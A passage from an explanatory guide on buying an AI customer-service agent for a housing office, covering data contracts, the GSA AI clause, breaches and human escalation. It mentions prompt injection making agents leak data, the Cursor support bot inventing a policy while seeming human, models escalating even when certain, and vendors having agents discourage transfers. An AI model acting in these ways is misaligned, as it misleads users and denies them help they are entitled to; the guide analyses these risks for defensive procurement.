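Under these terms, the message is deleted from the chat history on day 90, but the last backup containing it remains until day 125. If the vendor restores a backup between those dates, deleted conversations will reappear unless the vendor repeats the deletions.

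The retention period also determines how much a thief can take. At 2,000 conversations a day, a 90-day history holds 180,000 conversations and a one-year history holds 730,000.

### Seven promises and how to test them

Vendors tend to offer the same seven guarantees about data. Office staff can test several of them by messaging the agent as an invented tenant with a very unusual name and later searching for that name in places where it should not be.

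| Promise | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | Read the vendor's and the provider's terms; check the account settings | Nearly everything that happens inside the provider |
| Separation between customers | Search for the marked name from a second customer account | Faults that appear only under heavy load |
| Limited retention | Ask for the marked conversation after the period ends | Copies the vendor did not search |
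| Storage location | Compare the contract with the region settings of each service | Remote access from another country |
| Subcontractor list | Compare it with the companies that the vendor's software connects to | Subcontractors further down the chain |
| Deletion | Request it, then search the chat, logs, search index and exports | Backups that have not yet expired |
| Breach notice | Run a drill on a Friday evening and time the reply | How soon the vendor would notice a real breach |

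The promise not to train on customer data is the hardest to check from outside. Staff could ask a later model about the invented tenant, and a correct answer would be strong evidence that somebody had trained on the conversation. A wrong answer, or none, would prove very little, because models seldom reproduce a sentence that appeared once in their training data. The contract's wording therefore matters a great deal. A vendor that promises not to "train" may still reserve the right to "improve its services", or make an exception for conversations that users rate with a thumbs-up. The office should ask for a ban that covers training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and any reuse for other customers, with no exception for "anonymised" conversations.

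Separation between users' data is easier to test, but it can fail in ways nobody thought to test. On 20 March 2023, a fault in a caching library, software that stores frequently used data for quick access, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. A tester working alone would probably not have found the fault, because it depended on many requests arriving together.

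The office should ask where conversations are stored and where the people who can open them work. European regulators count it as a transfer abroad if a support engineer in another country can open a conversation stored on a server in Frankfurt.

A contract that requires notice "within 72 hours of confirming a breach" allows the vendor to investigate for weeks before the 72 hours begin, so the contract should count from when the vendor first suspects a breach. A SOC 2 report may cover some of the vendor's data-handling promises, but only if the vendor chose to include the confidentiality or privacy criteria.

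None of the seven promises prevents the agent itself from giving data away. An outsider may use prompt injection to get an agent to reveal information it can read or send that information elsewhere. The safest limits are again outside the model, in a database that restricts what the agent can read and network settings that restrict where it can send data.

### The processor contract under Article 28

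In the European Union, much of this must be in a contract. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A European housing office would be the controller and its vendor would be a processor. The model provider would usually be a sub-processor, a processor that another processor has hired.

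Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a binding contract that describes the data, the purpose and the duration. Under that contract the processor must:

- act only on the controller's documented instructions, including for transfers abroad;
- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure;
- hire sub-processors only with the controller's written authorisation;
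- help the controller answer residents who ask to see, correct or erase their data;
- help with security, breach notices and impact assessments;
- delete or return the data at the end, as the controller chooses;
- provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

The last duty is the most useful for a buyer that wants evidence, because it gives the buyer a legal right to see retention settings or access logs. Large vendors often try to satisfy it with a standard audit report. The office should make sure its contract also lets it ask specific questions, since a general report is unlikely to cover one agent's debugging log.

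The rules on sub-processors give the office limited control in practice. As controller, the office can give general authorisation in advance, and most cloud vendors ask for this in their contracts. The vendor must then announce new sub-processors and give the office a chance to object, but if it has already moved all its customers to a new model provider, the office's only choice may be to leave. The vendor must impose the same data protection duties on each sub-processor and remains fully liable to the office if one fails to meet them.

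A vendor that uses residents' messages to train a product for its own purposes counts as a controller for that use under Article 28, because it is no longer just following instructions. It therefore needs its own legal basis and answers directly to regulators.

A processor must report a breach to the controller "without undue delay". The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The regulation sets no limit in hours for the processor, so the office should write one into the contract, for example 24 hours.

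### The US government's clause

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Article 28, so federal buyers depend on contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 writing standard terms for AI, clause 552.239-7001. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), published on 6 March, was the first full text and covered every kind of AI. On 17 June, GSA published a revision limited to large language models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) and *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (Venable, 2026) describe the changes from a contractor's point of view. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September.

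| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data use | No training or improving of models, no use for marketing or business decisions, no keeping beyond the contract | Also no sale, and no transfer to unauthorised parties | Bans training unless the contract expressly authorises it; bans sale |
| Ownership | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work, and may use the system for any lawful government purpose | Contractor keeps its existing material "in its original form"; government may use the model only for the contract's work | Contractor keeps its material even if it changes during the contract |
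| Disclosure | All AI systems, within 30 days of award | All models and the companies behind them, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets a date; trade secrets exempt | Any changes made to the model for a foreign government; test methods on request |
| Change notice | 30 days before a material change to disclosed systems or suppliers; 7 days after finding a change that weakens safety or accuracy | 30 days before any planned material change, including a new model or weaker data controls; at once in an emergency | 30 days before a material change; 7 days for a harmful one; 5 business days after a provider announces that it is retiring a model |

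Lawyers disagree about whether the June text keeps the March draft's ban on a system refusing requests because of its maker's own policies. Letson and colleagues count the ban among the provisions that stayed, but Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA removed it. The ban would be awkward for a public-facing agent, which often has good reason to refuse.

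Both drafts restricted who could read government data. GSA's March draft called for "eyes off" handling, which meant people could look at the data only when strictly necessary and the government could see a log of each time they did. The June revision required automatic processing without human review of the content, and technical barriers to keep staff from viewing it.

The main industry objection was that many contractors don't control the model they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, made this objection in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It pointed out that a company which builds on someone else's model can't stop the provider's staff from reviewing content, or make the provider disclose how it configured the model. The clause also overrides the contractor's commercial agreements.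 The Coalition therefore asked for protection from liability when a provider refuses to cooperate.

If the vendor of a housing agent isn't responsible for its provider's conduct, the risk falls on the housing office, which has even less influence over the provider. A vendor that can't get a commitment from its provider should at least have to disclose this before the sale.

The Coalition also objected to the June text's ownership rules, under which the government would own an output even if it contained the contractor's reference material. If an agent quoted a paragraph from a vendor's handbook, the government could have claimed ownership of that paragraph. The Coalition's response to the March draft, *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), had warned that heavy burdens could drive companies out of the government market. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) adds that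 government ownership of data, combined with a ban on training, challenges the business models of many AI companies. That may be true, but it is also a reason for the ban, because a company that depends on customers' data for training has an incentive to interpret its promises narrowly.

GSA conceded several points in the final version of its AI contract clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause covers chatbots and agentic systems, but now only when the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying. Contractors must use "best efforts" to check subcontractors that handle government data, and can rely partly on the subcontractors' own attestations. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that hosting, support and security companies may access the data as far as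 the contract requires. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, still called the final version a significant improvement. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, did not comment.

The deletion rules are unusually thorough. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor must delete the original data and any fine-tuned models, search indexes, caches and backups at the end of a contract, and must document the deletion. The five-day notice for a retired model is less helpful because it runs from the provider's announcement. If the provider gives ten days' warning, the buyer may have only a few days to repeat its tests.

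The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change an agency makes to its own purchasing rules before formally amending them. The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, but Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), published on 17 November, still describes that step as planned.

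Cities may also come across the clause, because federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA's catalogue, and the March draft defined "Government" broadly enough to include them. An American housing office that buys its agent this way should ask whether its order contains the clause. Any other office can copy the clause's terms on training, deletion and change notice.

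### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to their Salesforce customer databases with an access token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password. Drift's systems held the tokens for all of these companies.

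Salesloft's investigation later found that intruders had been in its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce databases, and they searched that data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security researchers, who made the campaign public on 26 August, estimated that it could have affected more than 700 organisations.

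Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. By then Google had found that the thieves had also used tokens for other services connected to Drift, including tokens for a small number of Google email accounts.

Cloudflare, an internet security company, was among the victims and published a detailed account. Between 12 and 17 August, the thieves copied the text of its customer support cases. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

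Cloudflare's customers had written to its support staff and had no reason to think about a chat agent on its website. A promise by Salesforce to keep customers' data separate would not have protected them, because the thieves used valid tokens. The harm depended on how much data each token gave access to and how long it worked. The housing office should therefore ask for a list of every token the vendor holds, with its permissions and expiry date. A token that gives access only to the logged-in resident's record and expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that gives access to the whole tenancy database. The office also needs to be able to cancel the tokens without waiting for the vendor.

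The thieves deleted some of the jobs they had run in Salesforce, but Google found that this did not affect the underlying logs, so victims could still work out what had been stolen.

### A court order that stopped deletion

OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of users getting ChatGPT to reproduce the publishers' articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

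The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, so it applied to the chats of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of them unconnected to the case. It also covered companies that built products on OpenAI's models, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October, but the company still had to keep what it had already saved.

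During those months, a vendor running a housing agent on an ordinary OpenAI account could have promised the office deletion after 30 days and been unable to keep that promise. A European buyer would also have had a legal problem, because Article 28 of the GDPR lets a processor keep data after the contract ends only if EU or member state law requires it, and an American court order doesn't meet that condition.

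The preservation order did not affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve. For the most sensitive conversations, a buyer should prefer a provider that never stores the text to one that promises to delete it soon. The office should also require the vendor to report any order that stops a deletion, as far as the law allows, so that the office doesn't tell residents their messages have been deleted when they are still stored.

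### Full logs against data minimisation

The GDPR requires controllers to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. But staff who rely on audit logs want full details of all 2,000 daily conversations, because they can't know in advance which ones somebody will dispute.

The June version of the GSA clause favored privacy. According to Letson and colleagues, it required the contractor's audit logs to track processing without capturing the government data. Such logs would lack the exact arguments of each tool call. The final clause requires an audit trail with a summary of the agent's recorded steps, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* (2026).

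The final clause also treats ownership of logs differently. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that metadata and logs no longer count as "Data Outputs", which the government owns. A log entry that repeats a resident's message presumably still contains government data, since the message was an input. But the vendor could argue that it owns a bare record of the agent's actions. A buyer that borrows the clause should add a sentence giving itself access to those records and control over their deletion.

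Three techniques reduce the conflict. The first is redaction, in which software replaces names, numbers and addresses with labels such as "[phone]" before it writes the log. The software misses some of these details. If it caught 98% of phone numbers and residents sent 100 a day, about 730 a year would still end up in the log. It also has trouble with details that identify somebody only in context, such as "my husband works at the front desk of your office", and it can remove the number that a dispute is about.

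For that last problem, the vendor can store a keyed hash of the phone number. This is the same kind of hash used in a hash chain, but with a secret key mixed into the calculation. When a resident disputes a number, staff compute the keyed hash of the number in the database and compare it with the one in the log. If they match, the agent entered that number. The key is necessary because there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers, and without it a computer could hash them all and look for a match. The office should hold the key, or have a separate service do the calculation, so that the vendor's developers can't run that search.

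The second technique is to encrypt the conversation text with a different key from the action records. The vendor's developers can trace most faults from the action records, but have to ask the office before they read what a resident wrote. This protects only stored text, because the vendor's software and the model still have to read each message during the conversation. If the office loses its key, it also loses the evidence.

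The third is to keep the two parts for different lengths of time:

| Part | Form | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Action records | The eight log fields, with contact details as keyed hashes | Two years |
| Conversation text | Redacted and encrypted | 90 days |
| Text of a disputed conversation | The same | Until the dispute ends |
| Instructions, web pages and model version | Unchanged | Two years or more |

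The files in the last row should contain nothing about residents, so keeping them does not affect residents' privacy. The two-year period for action records is longer than usual. France's data protection authority recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep access logs for six months to a year. A European office would therefore have to justify the longer period, for example by citing the risk that a wrong address goes unnoticed until the next rent letter. Public records laws may require a city to keep some messages for even longer.

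Deleting the text early could break a hash chain that includes it. The vendor can avoid this by storing the text and a random value outside the chain, and putting only a hash of the two in the chain. After the vendor deletes the text and the random value, the chain still passes every check, and an auditor can see that a message existed but can't read it.

With this schedule, a resident who complains after six months can find out what the agent changed and under which login, but nobody can check what it told her. The office can find more errors within the 90 days by sending a confirmation after every change. It has to choose carefully where to send it, because a message to the old phone number would reveal a change made by a stranger but could also tell the husband that his wife has a new number.

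## Escalation to human staff

A resident who receives confirmation of a change she didn't request needs to reach someone who can reverse it. Vendors often promise "a human in the loop", but this can mean that a person approves an action in advance, takes over a conversation, or reviews it afterwards. A buyer should ask which one the vendor means, because each protects residents at a different stage.

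### Approval, takeover and review

When approval is required, the agent prepares a change to a resident's phone number, and the database accepts it only after a member of staff agrees. Only this arrangement can stop a wrong change before it happens, but the resident has to wait, and the protection depends on how carefully staff check the change. The evidence is a record showing that staff approved that exact change.

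In a takeover, a member of staff replaces the agent mid-conversation. This helps a resident whose problem the agent can't solve, but only if something triggers the transfer, and it doesn't undo anything the agent has already done.

In a review, staff read a sample of finished conversations a day or a week later. Reviews cost little and are good for finding recurring faults, but a resident who got a wrong answer benefits only if the office contacts her.

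*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in when something goes wrong, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. The housing office would probably want staff to approve contact changes, be able to take over any kind of conversation, and review a sample of answers.

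### How a takeover works

A takeover starts with a trigger. There are five common ones, and each can fail:

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Can I talk to someone?" | The agent keeps offering to help instead |
| Topic | Eviction, violence at home, a disputed debt | The resident uses words that the rule doesn't cover |
| Distress | "I can't cope with this any more" | A desperate resident writes calmly |
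| Low confidence | The agent finds no rule on subletting | The agent is wrong but confident |
| Repeated failure | The resident asks the same thing a third time | The resident gives up after the second |

The message from the resident who said she had left her husband and didn't want him to have her new number should set off the topic trigger. An agent that only updates the number has done what she asked, but a housing officer might also check whether her husband is a joint tenant who can see her file.

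A button labelled "talk to a person" is the most dependable trigger for escalation because ordinary software can handle it without the model. Repeated failure is harder to detect because it doesn't show in any single message. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system that counts events across the conversation, such as the agent's requests for clarification, and resets the counts when the customer changes the subject. The system can use the model's signals to suggest a transfer, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. A buyer can read these rules and test each one separately.

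All five triggers can fail together, as they probably did at Cursor, an AI coding tool. In April 2025, Cursor's users found that switching between devices logged them out. When one of them emailed customer support, "Sam" replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reports. Fortune reports that Sam was an AI bot that had invented this policy, and that a wave of cancellations followed. The user had no reason to ask for a person, because Sam seemed to be one. The answer was also clear and polite, so nothing in that exchange would have looked like a failure. A trigger that counted similar questions across conversations might have worked, because a sudden rise in complaints about logouts suggests a fault that the agent's instructions don't cover.

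Once escalation is triggered, the software has to give staff the conversation, the actions the agent tried and their results, so that the resident doesn't have to start again. A summary saves time, but the model that writes it may have misunderstood the resident, so staff should also have the original messages. The resident's login status should come from the login service, never from the summary. Otherwise a stranger who persuades the agent that he is the tenant will appear to staff to have been verified.

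The resident then joins a queue. The agent should tell her how long she will probably wait and pause any unfinished change. Urgent cases, such as an eviction due the next morning, should go first.

The person who replies needs the power to fix the problem. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that human representatives will help customers much if they have to follow a script or lack authority, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. At the housing office, the person who takes over should at least be able to restore an old phone number and stop a letter.

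If nobody is on duty late at night, the agent has to tell the user so, give an emergency number for problems such as a gas leak, and book a call at a stated time. It must also create a case that staff will see in the morning, because a model can write "a colleague will call you" when no colleague has been notified. The office can test this by sending a message on a Friday evening and checking whether anyone calls on Monday.

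### Four measures, and why the escalation rate isn't one

Suppose 100 of the office's 2,000 daily conversations need a person. The trigger catches 90% of these and wrongly escalates 10% of the other 1,900. Staff receive 90 + 190 = 280 conversations, and 10 residents who need a person don't get one.

| Measure | Definition | At the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Share of conversations needing a person that never reach one | 10 of 100, or 10% |
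| Needless escalations | Share of transfers that the agent could have handled | 190 of 280, or 68% |
| Time to a person | Time from the trigger to the first message from a member of staff | Depends on staffing |
| Resolution after transfer | Share of transfers after which the resident doesn't return with the same problem within seven days | To be measured |

A vendor could truthfully say that its trigger wrongly transfers only 10% of ordinary conversations, while staff find that two in three transfers are needless. The contract should state which total each percentage refers to. Transfers that residents ask for should be counted separately, because if they counted as needless, the vendor could improve its score by making the agent discourage people from asking. The time taken to reach a person should include the waits of residents who leave the queue, or the figures will omit long waits.

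Vendors like to quote a low escalation rate, which is the share of all conversations that go to staff, but this rate doesn't show whether the right residents are transferred. In the example it is 14%. An agent with no way to transfer anyone would have the lowest possible rate, zero. An agent that transferred 100 conversations a day at random would have a rate of 5%, the same as the share of conversations that need a person, but only about five of those it transferred would be ones that needed it.

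A vendor's pricing can also discourage escalation. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. A vendor paid this way earns more if its agent doesn't hand conversations to staff, even though the pricing seems fair to the customer.

Missed escalations are the hardest of the four to find. In the example, they make up 10 of the 1,720 conversations that the agent does not escalate. If staff read a random 100 of these, they have a 55% chance of seeing no missed escalations. They will find more by reading the conversations of residents who came back within a week or stopped in the middle of a request.

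The office can also test for them before launch, using scripted conversations in which the testers know whether a transfer is right. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a separate scoring category for correct transfers to a person. Without that category, a test of completed tasks would count every correct transfer as a failure and favour agents that never transfer customers.

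### Staffing the transfers

At eight minutes each, 280 transfers take 2,240 minutes, or about 37 staff hours a day. About 25 of those hours go to residents the agent could have helped. Some needless transfers will be shorter than eight minutes, so this is probably a little high. The office can change the workload by making the trigger looser or stricter:

| Trigger | Catches | Wrongly fires on | Transfers | Missed | Staff hours |
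|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 25% | 573 | 2 | 76 |
| As above | 90% | 10% | 280 | 10 | 37 |
| Strict | 70% | 3% | 127 | 30 | 17 |

Switching from the middle setting to the strict one saves 20 hours a day and leaves another 20 residents without the person they need. The office has to make that choice itself, because the vendor doesn't know what happens to residents who don't get a call back.

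Test results can make a trigger look much better than this. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports on an agent that questions distressed customers and sends them to the right team. In tests on synthetic scenarios, both its precision (the share of transfers that were right) and its recall (the share of necessary transfers that it made) were above 90%. But precision depends heavily on how many of the conversations need a person. If half of the test conversations do, a trigger that transfers 90% of them and wrongly transfers 10% of the others has a precision of 90%. At the housing office, where one conversation in 20 needs a person, the same trigger has a precision of 32%. A buyer should ask for the transfer rates for conversations that need a person and for those that don't, then calculate the precision for its own mix of conversations.

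More people may also want a person than need one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis, cites a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. If only a fifth of the office's residents pressed the button, staff would get 400 requests a day.

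The office also needs more staff than the 37 hours suggest, because residents don't arrive one at a time. If all 280 transfers come during an eight-hour day, they bring about 4.7 hours of work every hour, so five people could in theory cope. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals, conversations of widely varying length and residents who never give up, gives these waits:

| Staff on duty | Average wait | Answered within 3 minutes | Answered within 15 minutes |
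|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 minutes | 26% | 55% |
| 6 | 3 minutes | 71% | 96% |
| 7 | Under 1 minute | 90% | Over 99% |
| 8 | 18 seconds | 96% | Over 99% |

Adding a sixth person cuts the average wait by 17 minutes. Eight people work a combined 64 hours a day to handle 37 hours of conversations, but they can review finished conversations when the queue is empty.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls, by about 2,000 a week according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, describing rising call volumes, staff on overtime and team leaders answering phones in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union went to the national workplace tribunal, and the bank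 reversed the cuts in August. The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary.

Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each job, or nine a working day. Each call would have had to last about three quarters of an hour to fill 45 people's time. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, but it should have waited for that to happen before cutting jobs. The housing office should keep its phone staff until several months of its own queue records show that it needs fewer.

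### Do agents hand over when they should?

In theory, an agent should act when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of asking a person. If *p* is the probability that the agent is right, *w* the cost of a wrong action and *e* the cost of escalating, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*. The agent should therefore act only if

*p* > 1 − *e* ÷ *w*

If a staff check costs the housing office $4 and a wrong appointment costs $40, the agent should book without one whenever it is at least 90% likely to be right. If a wrong address costs $400 on average, the agent should be at least 99% likely to be right to change an address without a check.

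In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested whether language models behave this way. They gave eight models yes-or-no prediction tasks based on records of real decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. The researchers also told the model how accurate such predictions usually were, so they could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

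That threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so those two would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Moving an agent to a new model could greatly change the number of transfers even if its instructions stay the same, so the office should repeat its escalation tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

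When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. This is a good reason not to use the agent's own confidence as the main trigger for escalation. A failed login or a database error is a better signal because it doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment.

Clearer instructions helped some models. The researchers told them that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases without this information and with minimal reasoning, and in 87% with the information and more reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the information alone made little difference, but together with reasoning it raised the score from 62% to 79%. After further training on worked examples, Qwen chose correctly almost every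 time. Its score fell to about 84% when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, which nobody supplies in a real conversation with a resident. Stronger models are now available, and the tasks were single predictions instead of conversations, so the thresholds won't carry over to a housing agent.

The best evidence from real customers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment there with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled simple, standardised chats, while they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. In the standardised chats, the agent cut the average length by 16.8%, made no clear difference to how often customers came back with the same problem within seven days,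 and lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers then compared chats that the agent had started with similar chats that people had handled from the beginning:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
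| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Staff could save a chat if the agent handed it over only because it had reached its limits. Results were much worse when the software transferred the chat late, after the customer showed signs of frustration. Workers also put less effort into those chats, replying more slowly, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of winning the customer back.

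Alibaba randomly assigned the workers but not the type of escalation, so part of the difference may come from customers who would have been angry with anybody. Matching the chats on twelve characteristics reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The ratings also cover only 17% of chats. Still, the housing office has good reason to set its distress trigger early and accept some needless transfers. The last row gives another reason to be wary of low escalation rates, since the chats that never reached a person were by far the quickest but got much lower ratings.

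### When staff approve too readily

Approval and review depend on people noticing the agent's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors it causes: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. At the housing office, a clerk might approve a wrong phone number because the agent proposed it, or overlook a stranger's request because the agent didn't flag it.

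Both errors are well documented in other fields. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 flight experiment in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

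An approval screen with a large "approve" button and a long form for rejections makes mistakes more likely. Rejecting a change should take no more clicks than approving it. The screen should also show the resident's message beside the new number so that staff can easily compare them. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when the output is easy to check but can otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also helps. For example, a clerk could type the number from the resident's message, and the software could then compare it with the agent's version.

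It is uncertain how well this would work in an office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either theory or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. The housing office can test its own clerks by adding changes known to be wrong, on invented tenancies, to the ones they check. If clerks approve 6 out of 20, they are missing about 30%. At that rate, with 100 contact changes a day and one in 100 wrong, around two wrong changes a week would still get through.

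The office also has to decide when it can stop approving every change. Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, a dermatology company, offers a model. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla's AI has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

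An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and depression, sets higher numbers for physician review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026 the state still had physicians approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a reply to doctors on the state's medical board who were worried about the pilot. Nolla's numbers may be lower because acne creams carry less risk.

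Under the rule for clean runs, 100 patients without an error give an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, and 500 give a bound of 0.6%. This assumes that the physician catches every error, which is doubtful given the research on automation bias. A buyer that copies the scheme should also make each step depend on the errors found, because five bad prescriptions among 100 patients would not justify reducing oversight.

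The housing office would reach 300 contact changes in three days, too soon to have encountered a rent increase or a determined fraudster. Staff could approve every change for at least a month, which would take just over three hours a day at two minutes each. After that, they could review each change on the same day, and later check only a sample. They would go back to approving every change after a wrong change or a new model version.

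### Where the law gives people a right to a person

Few of the current and proposed rules would help a resident who is talking to a city's agent:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | Access to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Vendors of high-risk systems | None for the public; staff must be able to oversee the system |
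| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | After some fully automated decisions |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | In force; companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt | Large companies and providers of basic services | At any moment, on request |
| California's AB 1609 | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 | Companies with revenue above $500 million | Within 15 minutes, or by appointment |
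| New York City's rule | Proposed on 20 October 2026 | Businesses serving consumers in the city | In one step, or by a stated alternative |
| US Senate bill S. 2495 | In committee since July 2025 | Businesses with customer service | Immediately, on request |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to design it so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the buyer to assign this supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article gives residents a right to speak to a person.

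Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Removing a resident from a waiting list would be such a decision, but updating her phone number at her request hardly would. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A city would more often rely on a law, which must then contain suitable safeguards. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a clerk who only clicks "approve" doesn't count as human involvement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a European buyer should check the current text before writing a contract.

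Spain has gone furthest in requiring access to human staff. Under its customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), a company that uses a chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point. On average, 95% of these requests must be answered within three minutes. Meeting that target at the housing office would take eight people on duty. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. The service must be open during business hours, which for a company that sells online means whenever customers can buy something.

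The same law also produces the kind of evidence buyers want. Companies must measure their service every year and hire an accredited auditor to check that no measurement is more than 5% off. They must publish the audit and, in a dispute, prove that they complied. The law also covers central government, but probably not a city's housing office, because housing isn't among the listed basic services. There are no results yet because companies have twelve months to adapt, until 28 December 2026, according to the law firm Monlex.

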